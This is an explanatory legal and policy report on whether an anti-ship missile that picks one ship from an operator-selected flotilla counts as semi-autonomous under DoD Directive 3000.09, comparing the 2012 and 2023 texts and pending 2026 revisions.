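# Whether a missile that picks one ship from a group counts as operator-selected under DoD Directive 3000.09

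## What does the directive govern, and what does the missile decide?

DoD Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is the United States Department of Defense's policy on weapons that can carry out part of an attack without a person directing them. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012, and Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved its replacement in January 2023. The directive classifies weapons by how much of the decision to attack a given target is left to a human operator. If the operator selects the targets, the weapon is semi-autonomous and does not need the special approval from senior officials that autonomous weapons generally require. The operator may select a single target or a "specific target group", such as a flotilla of enemy ships.

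Anti-ship missiles can be hard to classify under that rule. An operator picks a group of ships and fires, and near the end of the flight, the missile's software picks which ship to hit. The directive uses the verb "select" for both choices, and the weapon's classification depends on whether the operator's selection of the group counts as selecting the ship the missile hits.

### An internal policy

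Under the Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), a Pentagon directive sets policy, assigns responsibilities and delegates authority to the department's components, which include the military services and the combatant commands. (The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025.) To direct the public or another agency, the department has to go through the Code of Federal Regulations, the published body of federal rules. Directive 3000.09 therefore binds the Navy and the officials who buy its missiles. It affects a manufacturer only through what those officials agree to develop and buy, and it does not apply to foreign navies.

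The directive is Defense Department policy, not a statute or treaty, and the department can rewrite it. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), Congress requires the secretary to notify the defense committees of any change within 30 days and explain it, and to report every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The law of war applies separately, so whether a missile is classed as semi-autonomous or autonomous does not determine whether a particular attack is legal.

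The directive's wording may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June 2026, gave the secretary 90 days to issue an update and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no updated text appears to have been made public by early December 2026, so the 2023 text is the latest one publicly available. The department's new drafting rules limit a directive of this kind to 12 pages and exclude procedures from it. The 2023 text is about two dozen pages long, so an update could reorganise the policy as well as reword it.

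### What it is for and what it leaves out

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) set out guidelines to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", and the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) kept that purpose. An unintended engagement is a use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. For example, a missile might hit a merchant ship sailing near a group of warships. The many possible causes include software errors, jamming, decoys and human mistakes. The 2023 glossary adds that minimising failure means reducing the risk of unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, not reaching the lowest possible risk by never attacking anything.

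The directive is thus a scheme for managing risk. The Congressional Research Service notes that, contrary to a number of news reports, US policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a think-tank analysis published before the 2023 reissue, adds that the directive does not require a "human in the loop", a phrase that did not appear in the department's policy. Both versions require that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and this standard applies to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons.

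The reissue kept this basic approach. In its press release, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, the Pentagon attributed the update to a decade of change in the department and the world, and to its own deadlines for reissuing directives. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns against such weapons, said the new text revised the old policy without radically changing it, and called the result an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

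The 2023 version of the directive excludes unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand (its examples are laser-guided and wire-guided ones), mines, unexploded ordnance, unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapons. The first two exclusions are easy to explain, because an unguided shell cannot select a target after it is fired and a laser-guided bomb flies to the spot that someone is marking. The exclusion of mines is less obvious, since a naval mine can strike whichever ship sets it off, with no person choosing that ship at the time.

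No such exclusion applies to an anti-ship missile with its own recognition software. Both versions of the directive expressly cover guided munitions that can select targets for themselves, which the 2023 version describes as "capable of automated target selection". A missile that counts as semi-autonomous is exempt only from the senior approval and remains subject to the directive's requirements for testing, training and human judgment.

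### Three categories, two of them nested

An *autonomous weapon system* can select and attack targets without further action by an operator once a person has activated it. An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system* has the same ability but is also designed to let an operator stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. The 2012 text called this type "human-supervised." A *semi-autonomous weapon system* is meant to attack only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

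The directive's glossary defines supervised weapons as a type of autonomous weapon. A weapon is semi-autonomous only if the operator selected the target, and the ability to call off an attack does not meet that requirement. Commentators often place supervised weapons midway between semi-autonomous and autonomous ones. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article in the online law and security journal Just Security, does so. This scale fairly reflects how much control a person has, but it does not match the directive's categories.

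The Congressional Research Service says the categories depend on the operator's role rather than on how advanced the technology is. A semi-autonomous weapon may use software to acquire, track and identify potential targets, rank the targets already selected, time the shot and steer the final approach, as long as an operator decides what to attack. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, written after the June 2026 memorandum, similarly calls the definition of an autonomous weapon "functional, not physical". A fairly old machine can therefore count as autonomous. Just Security gives the example of the Harpy, an Israeli drone from the early 1990s that detects and destroys enemy radar emitters, and says it arguably met the Pentagon's definition.

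The same article describes the reverse case, the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator has to approve each attack. Just Security concludes that a weapon's category depends partly on how a military chooses to use it. This is only partly right, because the 2023 exemption from senior approval covers only semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously. A weapon with such a mode would not qualify just because its crew habitually left the mode switched off.

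### One attack, step by step

Suppose four enemy warships are sailing together, 200 nautical miles from the ship that will fire on them. Missiles differ, but an attack with one that finds its own target at the end of its flight goes roughly as follows.

A patrol aircraft, a satellite or a distant radar first detects the four ships. Software turns the raw signals into tracks and may suggest to the operator what each ship is. The directive permits this kind of help in a semi-autonomous weapon, and nobody has yet decided to attack. How much the software shapes that later decision is disputed. CSIS argues that programs that assign targets to weapons should themselves count as autonomous weapon systems if they can select and engage targets without an operator, but the software in this case only informs the operator.

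A commander then authorises the attack, and an operator selects what to strike, which may be one of the four ships or the four as a group. The crew also sets the route, the point at which the missile will start looking for ships and, where the design allows it, the kinds of ship to prioritise. These pre-launch decisions limit everything the missile can do afterwards.

The crew then fires the missile. Under the directive, a weapon can still count as semi-autonomous if software times the shot. Once a "fire and forget" missile is launched, the crew can no longer affect the outcome. Other missiles carry a radio link that lets the crew update the ships' position or call off the attack for as long as the link holds.

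In the middle of the flight, the missile's autopilot steers it along the planned course but doesn't choose among targets. A missile flying at 500 knots takes 24 minutes to cover 200 nautical miles, and in that time a ship doing 25 knots can travel 10 nautical miles in any direction. Without fresh information, the four ships could be anywhere in a circle 20 nautical miles across. Coordinates fixed at launch would probably lead the missile to empty water, so it needs a way to find ships itself.

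The missile finds its target with a *seeker*, a sensor in its nose that typically uses radar or infrared. The seeker switches on at the planned point, and the area in which it can then detect a target and lock on to it is the *acquisition basket*. The crew chose roughly where the basket would fall, but what is inside it depends on where the ships have gone and who else is sailing there. The directive calls this type of weapon "lock-on-after-launch" because the seeker first locks on to a target in flight. It treats such missiles as semi-autonomous when they rely on tactics, techniques and procedures, the rules by which crews plan and carry out an attack, to maximize the chance that the basket holds only targets the operator selected.

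If the seeker detects several ships, *onboard recognition* software sorts them. It compares what the seeker measures, such as the pattern of a radar echo or the outline of a hot hull, with stored descriptions of ships. It then scores how well each contact matches and applies a rule that people loaded beforehand. The rule might be to select the best match to a particular class of destroyer or, if nothing matches well enough, the largest warship. When people speak of the missile "choosing", they mean this calculation. The missile's designers and the crew know the rule but not which contact it will select, because that depends on the angle of approach, the weather, any decoys, and how the ships' positions have changed since launch.

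In the final approach, the missile steers into the ship its software picked, and without a working link no one can confirm or reverse that choice. Under the 2023 policy, a weapon that cannot complete its engagement within the time and area that commanders and operators intended must break off or obtain further input from an operator. A missile that finds no acceptable match in its basket should therefore not simply keep searching until it finds some other ship. But this requirement covers only when and where the attack takes place, so a missile that hits any of the four warships on time and in the intended area satisfies it.

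### What "the missile picks the target" can mean

The same seeker and the same software can do quite different jobs, depending on what the operator settled before launch.

In the simplest case, the operator has chosen one ship, such as the only destroyer in a flotilla, and the missile has to distinguish it from the three frigates around it. The software is *confirming the chosen ship*. Hitting a frigate would be an error, possibly a grave one, because the operator had already chosen the destroyer.

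At the other extreme, the operator chose no particular ships. The missile flies to a stretch of sea and attacks any vessel there that matches a given class, including one the operator may never have known was there. This is *searching an area for a type of ship*, much as the Harpy searches for radars. The 2023 text explicitly excludes a type of target from counting as a specific target group, so an operator who has named only a type has not selected a target in the directive's sense.

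*Choice within the group*, the subject of this report, lies between these two. The operator knows of four particular ships and has decided to attack them as a group, but has not decided which one this missile will hit. Any of the four is an acceptable target and the software selects one, whereas the missile sent after the lone destroyer has only one right target to find. Unlike a missile searching for a type, this one may attack only ships that a person has already picked out. Small changes in the facts can move an attack from one of these three tasks to another, though the last minute of flight could look the same from outside in all of them. If the operator orders a strike on "the destroyer" and the flotilla turns out to have two, the missile has to choose between ships rather than confirm one. If the flotilla scatters among other vessels of the same classes and the missile can no longer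 tell which ones the operator meant, the choice among four known ships starts to look like a search for a type.

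## What do the 2012 and 2023 texts say about a choice within a group?

In the earlier example, an operator picks four enemy warships as a group and fires one missile, whose software then chooses one of them. The missile's classification under the directive depends on a few glossary entries. In 2012 the Pentagon allowed operators of semi-autonomous weapons to select "specific target groups" but did not define the phrase. In 2023 it added a definition with a flotilla as one of the examples, which on a plain reading makes the missile semi-autonomous. But other wording in the glossary, some of it also new in 2023, suggests that it is not.

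### The two glossaries side by side

The table compares the entries in the 2012 and 2023 texts that are relevant to a choice within the group. Words in quotation marks are the directive's own.

| Entry | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon system | Once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator" | Same, with "an operator" for "a human operator" |
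| Semi-autonomous weapon system | Once activated, "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that a human operator has selected | Same, with "an operator" for "a human operator" |
| What a semi-autonomous weapon may automate | Among other things, "identifying potential targets", "prioritizing selected targets" and homing in on selected targets | Same |
| Condition on that automation | "Human control" over "the decision to select individual targets and specific target groups" | "Operator control" over the same decision |
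| Specific target group | No definition | A "discrete group of potential targets", such as "a particular flotilla of enemy vessels"; not "a general class of targets or a specific type of target" |
| Target selection | The "determination" that an individual target or specific group "is to be engaged" | The "identification" of an individual target or specific group "for engagement" |
| Operator | A person who operates a weapon system | A person who operates "a platform or weapon system" |
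| Unintended engagement | Force "resulting in damage to persons or objects" that human operators did not intend as targets | Force "against persons or objects" that commanders or operators did not intend as targets |

The 2012 column gives the original wording. The department amended the directive with a numbered change in May 2017 and reissued the whole policy in January 2023. Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon working group that drafted the original, annotated the new text in *NOTEWORTHY* (Scharre 2023) for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The think tank's introduction calls the 2023 version the first major update since 2012, which implies that the 2017 change was minor.

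The 2023 text drops "human" before "operator", but this does not let a computer fill the role, because both glossaries define an operator as a person. It also adds "platform", so an officer on the launching ship counts as an operator even if nobody can control the missile after launch. The 2023 definition of unintended engagements is slightly wider. Only that definition clearly covers a missile that dives at a merchant ship and misses, because the missile has used force "against" the ship without damaging it.

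### What "specific target groups" could mean in 2012

Without a definition, a reader could take the 2012 phrase narrowly or broadly. On a narrow reading, the operator may name several targets at once, but a person still has to decide which missile goes to which ship. The four warships would then be four individual targets on one list, and a missile that picked one of them by its own rule would have made a choice that belonged to the operator.

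If "specific" is read broadly to mean just "specified", hardly any self-guided weapon would be autonomous, because they all attack things that fit a description their makers or users have loaded into them. An operator who asked for "destroyers of this class, in this area" would have selected a group, whether or not anyone had seen such a ship there. Even the Harpy could count as operator-selected, with "enemy radars" as its group.

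The 2012 text better supports an intermediate reading, in which a group is a real set of objects that the operator has located and the weapon may choose one of them. Its clause on fire-and-forget missiles assumes that a target group can be inside a seeker's acquisition basket at a given moment. That is possible only if the group consists of physical objects, such as the ships in a flotilla, rather than a description of targets. A seeker with a whole flotilla in view must then home in on one ship. The text also lists "sub-munitions", the small weapons that a larger one scatters over an area, among the things that can be semi-autonomous, even though an operator could hardly assign each one its own target.

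Another clue is a rule on lost communications, which barred weapons aboard uncrewed platforms from autonomously selecting and engaging targets that had "not been previously selected by an authorized human operator". This wording allows for a target that a person selects first, perhaps as part of a group, and the weapon then selects again. If the drafters had thought that only people could select, they could have barred the weapon from selecting anything.

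These are inferences from the wording, since the 2012 directive has no commentary explaining the phrase. Officials did describe the reissue's general aim. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, told an interviewer the year before that its "fundamental approach" remained sound (Breaking Defense, 2023). Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive* (2023), drawing on a Pentagon report, described the core of the directive as unchanged. Scharre thought the many procedural clarifications showed that people in the department had wanted more guidance on applying the review.

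If the core of the directive did not change, officials probably already understood target groups the way the new definition describes them. The in-between reading would then have been the department's own view before 2023. There is little evidence for this, though, and a programme office that had relied on the broad reading would have seen the same "clarification" as a new restriction.

### Why the flotilla case comes out semi-autonomous in 2023

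The 2023 definition fits the four warships closely. They are particular ships sailing together, so they are a "discrete group of potential targets" and a flotilla, which is one of the listed examples. A person selected them before launch, and the crew intends the missile to hit one of those four and nothing else. A semi-autonomous weapon must be intended to engage only individual targets *or* specific target groups that an operator has selected, and the "or" makes selecting the group sufficient. The definition does not require the operator to also pick the ship within the group, or the missile to attack every ship in it.

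The narrow reading is hard to reconcile with this text. If the operator had to choose each ship, the department would have had no reason to mention flotillas as well as "individual targets." The broad reading fails because the definition excludes general classes and specific types, such as a particular model of tank. Just Security notes that the repeated word "particular" in the examples "could suggest" that a category like "any armored vehicle" would be too loose, but the sentence after the examples expressly excludes such categories.

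Because of this exclusion, it matters how the operator specifies the targets. "The four ships that the patrol aircraft is tracking" is a specific target group, but "frigates of this class" is not, even if those four ships are the only such frigates within range. The missile could carry the same stored ship descriptions and hit the same ship under either order, but an operator who gives the second order has decided only what type of ship to attack, not to attack those four ships in particular.

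The definition of an unintended engagement is consistent with this result. Someone who orders an attack on the flotilla intends every ship in it as a possible target. A hit on any of the four is therefore not the kind of accident that the department wrote the policy to prevent, such as a hit on a passing tanker. This assumes that the four ships are still one group when the missile arrives and that the seeker finds no other ships.

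### When the missile "identifies" a ship

The 2023 change from "determination" to "identification" makes it harder to call the missile operator-selected. Determining that a target is to be engaged sounds like a commander's decision to attack. Picking one ship out of four radar echoes sounds more like identification. If the missile identifies an individual ship for engagement, it performs target selection as the 2023 glossary defines it, and a weapon that can select and engage targets without further intervention is autonomous.

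When a missile's software chooses within a group of four ships, it goes beyond recognising them and fixes on one to hit, which is hard to call anything other than identifying an individual target for engagement. The same glossary does let semi-autonomous weapons automate "identifying potential targets", so one could argue that the department cannot have meant to keep all identification for people. On this view, the missile identifies ships only in the weaker sense of recognising what each one is, and the operator has already marked them "for engagement". This reading works well for a missile that has to confirm one chosen destroyer among three frigates, but less well for one that makes the choice itself.

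The older word, "determination," made it easier to argue that the operator made the only real decision. It would not have avoided the problem entirely, because software that ranks four ships and steers the missile into the top-ranked one can also be said to determine which ship to engage.

Elsewhere in the 2023 text, the department seems willing to describe weapons as selecting targets. Outside the glossary, the phrase "target selection" occurs twice, both times referring to something the weapon does. The directive covers guided munitions "capable of automated target selection", and senior reviewers have to consider a weapon's "target selection and engagement logic". In the 2012 text, the phrase appeared only in the glossary, and the corresponding line on munitions covered those that "can independently select and discriminate targets".

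The 2023 wording is more neutral than the 2012 wording. "Independently" could suggest that the missile acts without a human decision, and "discriminate" recalls the legal duty to distinguish military targets from civilians, which falls on people. Scharre, who promised to comment only on the most significant changes, did not mention this one. "Automated" also covers both old and new technology. According to Lawfare, an online journal of law and national security, the reissue clearly distinguishes AI from autonomy, which the 2012 version did not. A missile that compares radar echoes with a fixed library of ship profiles therefore falls within the directive's scope just as much as one that uses a neural network.

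Under that definition, the phrase describes a munition that can automatically identify an individual target for engagement. The directive places such munitions under the joint heading of "autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems" and does not assign them all to the autonomous category. That does not prove that any of them are semi-autonomous, but it would be odd wording if automated selection always made a weapon autonomous.

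The semi-autonomous definition limits what the weapon may engage to targets or groups that an operator has selected, but it does not forbid the weapon to select within a group. An operator could therefore select a flotilla, and the missile could select one ship in it 20 minutes later. On this reading, the missile qualifies as semi-autonomous because the operator made the earlier selection and the missile is meant to stay within it. However, the missile also appears to fit the definition of an autonomous weapon.

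### "Can" and "is intended to"

The same missile can meet both definitions because a weapon counts as autonomous based on what it *can* do and as semi-autonomous based on what it *is intended to* do.

Suppose a crew fires the missile at the four warships on Monday. On Tuesday, another crew fires an identical missile at a stretch of sea that nobody has searched, with orders to hit any frigate of a given class. Because the missile is capable of Tuesday's attack, it also meets the autonomous test on Monday, even though Monday's crew is using it only against ships that a person has picked.

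Under the 2023 text, a missile that meets the definitions of both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous weapon can skip senior review if its intended use is wholly semi-autonomous. The approval rule first excepts weapons "intended to be used in a manner" on the list of exemptions, then requires approval for other autonomous weapons. A question in the directive's flow chart is likewise whether the weapon is "only intended to be used as a semi-autonomous weapon system". The 2012 text also based its exemptions on intended use.

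The 2023 reissue tightened the rule for weapons with more than one mode. Under the 2012 wording, a programme could have argued that a missile with an autonomous mode was exempt if the Navy planned to use only its other mode. The 2023 text requires review for weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. Scharre summarises the change as meaning that any weapon with an autonomous mode must go through review. Aegis, the combat system on many US warships, and the Army's Patriot air defence system, for example, both have modes with different degrees of autonomy.

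The directive's wording is slightly narrower than Scharre's summary. An exempt weapon must have no mode in which it is "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system", so the rule on modes still depends on the weapon's purpose. A switch labelled "area search" would be fairly clear evidence of such a mode. But many missiles may have no such switch, only a program that carries out whatever plan the crew loads. That program would choose within a group if the plan contains four tracked ships, and search for a type of ship if the plan contains an area and a ship class.

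The glossary does not define "mode", so it does not settle whether those are two modes or one. If the planning software accepts the area-search plan and the manual explains how to enter it, the Navy would find it hard to deny that the missile has an autonomous mode. If the missile could carry out such a plan but no one has provided a way to load it, the wording favours the exemption.

Commentators sometimes paraphrase the definitions in ways that remove the overlap. Just Security describes a semi-autonomous weapon as one that "can" only engage what an operator has selected. Taken literally, that test is far stricter than the directive's. Almost any missile with a seeker is physically able to hit the wrong ship, so almost none would be semi-autonomous. The same article describes a fully autonomous weapon as one that is "able and authorized" to select and engage targets without a person. The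 directive's definition does not include "authorized". Adding the word would make the two categories distinct, but a commander's orders could then move a missile from one to the other without any change to the missile.

The directive does not specify whose intention counts, but a manufacturer or service must do more than declare a harmless purpose. Under the 2023 text, acquisition guidance must require officials to document that a weapon's intended use falls within an exemption, before formal development and again before fielding. Combatant commanders must use weapons in line with each weapon's approval as autonomous or semi-autonomous, and need specific approval to go outside the exemptions. So a commander who ordered Tuesday's attack with a missile approved only for Monday's would violate the policy, though nothing in the missile itself would prevent the attack. This is presumably what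 Just Security means by calling some weapons semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone".

### What "and" requires and what "prioritizing" permits

Under the 2023 glossary, a semi-autonomous weapon may automate many functions, but only if operators keep control over "the decision to select individual targets *and* specific target groups". The glossary joins individual targets and groups with "or" everywhere else. Read strictly, the "and" requires an operator to control both kinds of selection. On this reading, the missile fails the condition because it selected the individual ship and the operator selected only the flotilla.

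On a looser reading, operators must control whichever kind of selection they are making. If they send a missile after one ship, they must select that ship; if they send it after a flotilla, they must select the flotilla. A strict reader can object that attacking a flotilla involves both kinds of selection and that the missile makes one of them. But if that disqualifies the missile, it is hard to see what the group category is for. A single conventional missile cannot sink a whole flotilla, so using one to attack the group always means attacking some member of it. The strict reading would leave the category for unusual weapons that damage the whole group at once, or for attacks in which a person has already assigned every missile its ship. A flight of aircraft, a formation of tanks and a flotilla would be strange examples of so small a category.

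The sentence also calls for control over the decision, which an operator can have without making every choice in person. An operator who accepts any of the four ships as a target and sets the rule the missile uses to rank them has a good deal of control over how it chooses. The case for operator control is weaker if the manufacturer fixed the rule years earlier and the operator cannot change it or does not know it. The directive does not distinguish between these situations here, but it does require training that helps operators understand how a weapon's autonomy works and what its limits are.

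The 2012 text already contained the "and". The department kept it in 2023, when it changed "human control" to "operator control" in the same sentence and added the flotilla example a few lines below. The department evidently saw no contradiction between the "and" and the example, which is some evidence against the strict reading.

The directive comes closest to explicitly permitting a choice within the group when it lists "prioritizing selected targets" among the functions that a weapon may automate. For a weapon with many shots, prioritizing sets the order in which it attacks the targets. A missile has only one shot, so ranking one ship first means choosing it as the only ship to hit.

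The difficulty is the word "selected". The list distinguishes "potential targets", which the weapon may acquire, track and identify, from "selected targets", which it may prioritise and home in on. The 2023 definition calls the members of a target group "potential targets". One could therefore argue that the ships in a flotilla remain potential targets until something selects one of them, and that the permission to prioritise does not apply until then.

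That seems to read too much into the word "potential". The entry defines a target group whether or not anyone has selected it, and until someone does, its members can only be potential targets. Once an operator selects the flotilla, it is natural to call its ships selected targets and to let the missile rank them.

These two arguments may not settle the question for a fire-and-forget missile. The glossary covers such missiles in a separate clause, which relies on procedures to keep other ships out of the acquisition basket and does not repeat the condition about operator control. A missile that did not qualify under the strict reading of "and" might still qualify under that clause.

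### The missing rule on lost communications

The 2012 text also required semi-autonomous weapons aboard uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if communications failed, they would not select and engage targets that an authorised person had not already selected. An armed drone boat that lost its link on the way to the flotilla could still attack the four ships its operator had picked, but not a fifth ship it met along the way. The 2023 text has no equivalent rule.

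This changes nothing for a missile fired from a crewed destroyer. The 2012 rule covered weapons on platforms without an operator aboard, and a missile in flight was probably not a "platform" in this sense, because the same paragraph listed munitions separately. The same missile on an uncrewed boat would have been subject to the rule. In 2012, a weapon that failed the rule needed senior approval, because that requirement applied to any "autonomous or semi-autonomous" weapon outside the exemptions. The 2023 text requires that approval only for autonomous weapons.

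Other provisions partly offset the loss. Under the 2023 wording, a weapon designed to look for new targets when its link drops would need review because it would have an autonomous mode. The 2023 text also adds a requirement to complete an attack within the intended area, while the 2012 text mentioned only time. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons "unbounded in time and geography".

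But a drone boat that lost contact could sink a fifth ship without exceeding the limits on time and area. Unlike those limits, the deleted rule directly distinguished ships a person had selected from ships nobody had. Scharre also points out that the reissue softened the general standard for testing and training, which once had to "ensure" that weapons work as expected and now have to "provide sufficient confidence" that they do.

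### The text now in force

The update due by 3 September 2026 does not appear to be public, so there are no new definitions to compare. The White House memorandum that ordered the update rescinded the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security but did not cancel the directive. The 2023 definitions therefore remain in force unless the department has replaced them and told only the congressional defence committees.

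The memorandum gives few hints about what the new definitions might be. It does not mention target groups, target selection or semi-autonomous weapons. It calls for an update that keeps up with AI, respects the chain of command and follows the administration's wider policy, which includes removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". That policy also requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

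Two of those terms would be relevant to the missile if the department added them to the directive. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to "take corrective action as needed". A missile without a radio link would fit this definition poorly, because nobody can correct its choice of ship after launch. Steerability, the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, fits the missile better, because a crew can load a rule for ranking ships before launch. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, so some of the relevant policy may never become public.

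The 2012 text required the department to reissue it, cancel it or certify it as current within five years, and set an expiry date of 21 November 2022 if the department did none of these. CSIS describes the yearly reviews that are to follow the 2023 update as the policy's first fixed revision cycle, but they are only the first annual one.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the pace of the rewrite. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June, Gallego (2026) asked whether the department had analysed how a quick rewrite might increase the risk of friendly fire and civilian harm. His questions covered both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, and he asked for answers by 26 June. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, he had received no reply about a week after sending the letter.

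A Defense Department official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The 2023 text does not contain that phrase, and it includes a procedure for approving weapons that select and engage targets without further human input. Horowitz was less worried than Gallego about an update. He told NOTUS that the current version was meant to adapt to new technology and that the military would want reliable weapons anyway.

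Congress may also change what the definitions apply to. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would direct the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". It would matter to the flotilla case because software might have proposed the four ships as a group. Anyone asking whether the operator really selected them would then have to examine the planning process as well as the missile. A Senate committee approved more detailed rules on autonomous weapons, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described their path through the full Congress as uncertain.

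A revised directive could resolve most of the doubts about the flotilla with small edits. It could state whether a weapon may choose among the members of a group that an operator has selected. It could also replace "and" with "or" in the condition on operator control, and define "mode". Just Security asks for clarification of how tightly bound a group has to be. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, urges Congress to put the revised weapons rules into law once the department issues them. If Congress copied the current definitions into law, the department could no longer fix their ambiguities on its own.

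## When do several ships stop being one specific target group?

The phrase "specific target groups" caused considerable confusion before the Pentagon defined it in 2023. Scharre called the new definition the most significant clarification in the reissued directive, because it affects what counts as an autonomous weapon. In July 2026 Noah Tan complained in Just Security that the department still "does not clearly outline how tightly bound a specific target group must be". The definition works well for ships sailing together with no others nearby, but it gives much less help once the ships separate, other ships arrive, or the operator describes a target without having located it.

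This section uses six cases to test the limits of the definition. In each, a ship counts as covered if the operator's selection includes it. Coverage is judged for a single attack, while the missile's category depends on its intended use. An accidental hit on the wrong ship therefore does not change the category, but planning to use the missile for attacks outside the definition would require senior review unless another exemption applied.

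### "Discrete" and "particular"

The definition requires a "discrete group". In ordinary English, that could mean a group with nothing else near it or one whose members are clearly identifiable. Three warships on an empty sea fit both meanings. If a tanker passes between them, they fit only the second.

The department used "particular" to describe both a specific target group ("a particular flotilla of enemy vessels") and something that is not one ("a particular model of tank"), so the word alone does not show that a target group is specific. The group must consist of actual objects, so a kind of object does not qualify, however precisely the operator defines it.

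The definition does not specify whether the group must be discrete when the operator selects it, when the crew fires or when the seeker switches on. The situation can change considerably between those moments if the missile flies for 20 minutes or more.

### Membership, place or description

There are at least three ways to decide which ships are in a group. Under a *membership* reading, the group is the ships the operator picked out, wherever they go afterwards. Under a *place* reading, it is whatever ships are in a chosen area of sea when the missile arrives. Under a *description* reading, it is whatever matches a profile, such as a destroyer of a given class.

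Ships that only share a description are not a specific target group, because the last sentence of the definition excludes types of target. American targeting doctrine suggests that a shared location is not enough either. NATO's joint targeting manual, *AJP-3.9*, includes "any area" in its definition of a target. The United States entered a reservation because its own doctrine limits a target to "an entity or object" that performs a function for the enemy. By that standard, an American operator who draws a box on a chart has marked an area but has not yet selected a target. This is only supporting evidence, since the reservation concerns coalition operations and the directive does not define "target".

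That leaves membership, which the same doctrine makes more complicated than a list of ships. The Federation of American Scientists quotes a 2016 Joint Chiefs of Staff manual under which an organisation, such as a motorised infantry brigade, can be a target. A brigade is still the same brigade after it gains a battalion. If the same is true of a flotilla, an operator selects the flotilla, and the ships in it can change later. The directive's 2023 wording fits a list somewhat better, because it describes a group *of* potential targets, which makes the individual ships the targets.

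Membership is hard to apply in practice because the missile's recognition software identifies ships by stored descriptions rather than by name, and two sister ships may match the same description equally well. The crew chooses ships by membership, but the missile has to find them by place and description, looking where they are expected to be for something that resembles them. As long as the ships stay together and no others arrive, membership, place and description all identify the same ships.

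The question is easier when the targets don't move. Tan describes Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian drone attack on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025. Operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could then identify and prioritise targets by onboard vision even after losing the radio signal. Parked aircraft are still on the same tarmac when the drone arrives, so it matters little whether the operator defined the group by a list, a place or a description. That choice can matter a great deal for ships under way, because they keep moving while the missile is in flight.

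### Three warships together, and a hit on the largest

Suppose a patrol aircraft is tracking three enemy warships, the operator selects all three, and the missile hits the largest. The three count as a specific target group selected by the operator, because someone has found those particular ships and it is clear which ships belong to the group. The description "the largest" only ranks ships the operator has already selected, so it can't add another ship. If the operator knows which ship is the largest, the order amounts to selecting that ship, and the software only has to confirm which one it is.

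The case of three known ships is also fairly defensible under the law of war. Sari (2026) argues in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the duty to verify a target applies to the actual person or object attacked, so it isn't fulfilled until someone or something has identified that target. With three known ships, the crew can establish before launch that every candidate is an enemy warship, leaving the missile to determine only which one to attack.

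Someone who thinks a person should choose each target will not accept this. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) comes close to that position, objecting that autonomous weapons "do not allow the user to choose, or even know, the specific target" (ICRC 2026). The operator here knows all three ships but not which one the missile will hit. If "specific target" means a single ship, the ICRC's objection applies to this missile. The directive avoids the problem by letting the operator select a group.

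### The ships scatter

If the three ships scatter while the missile is in flight, the seeker may find only one of them, or none, when it switches on at the planned point. Two ships that turn directly away from each other, each at 25 knots, are nearly 17 nautical miles apart after 20 minutes.

The directive's wording can support either answer when the selected ships have separated. They are still the ships the operator selected before launch, and nothing in the definition says a ship leaves a group by sailing away from it. On the other hand, the directive's examples are a flight, a formation and a flotilla, which all normally travel together, and a tank formation that has broken up is no longer a formation. "Flotilla" fits separated ships a little better, since navies also use the word for a standing unit whose ships may be far apart.

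In Tan's main example, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have split up to seek cover. Tan accepts that the formation would at first seem to qualify as a specific target group, but finds it uncertain whether the swarm should then be free to search for individual tanks that "supposedly belong" to it, even within a fixed area. Such a search "would arguably break the chain of human judgment". Tan adds that if the drones then violated the laws of armed conflict, it is unclear whether or how the commander who approved the strike would be responsible.

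The word "supposedly" in Tan's example matters because it leaves open whether the drones can tell the original tanks from others. If they could, searching for those tanks would carry out the commander's choice, much as a missile does when it follows one ship through a turn. If they can't, they are searching for a type of target, anything in the area that resembles such a tank. Doubt about whether the drones can identify the original tanks weakens the claim that a person selected the target more than the tanks' spreading out does.

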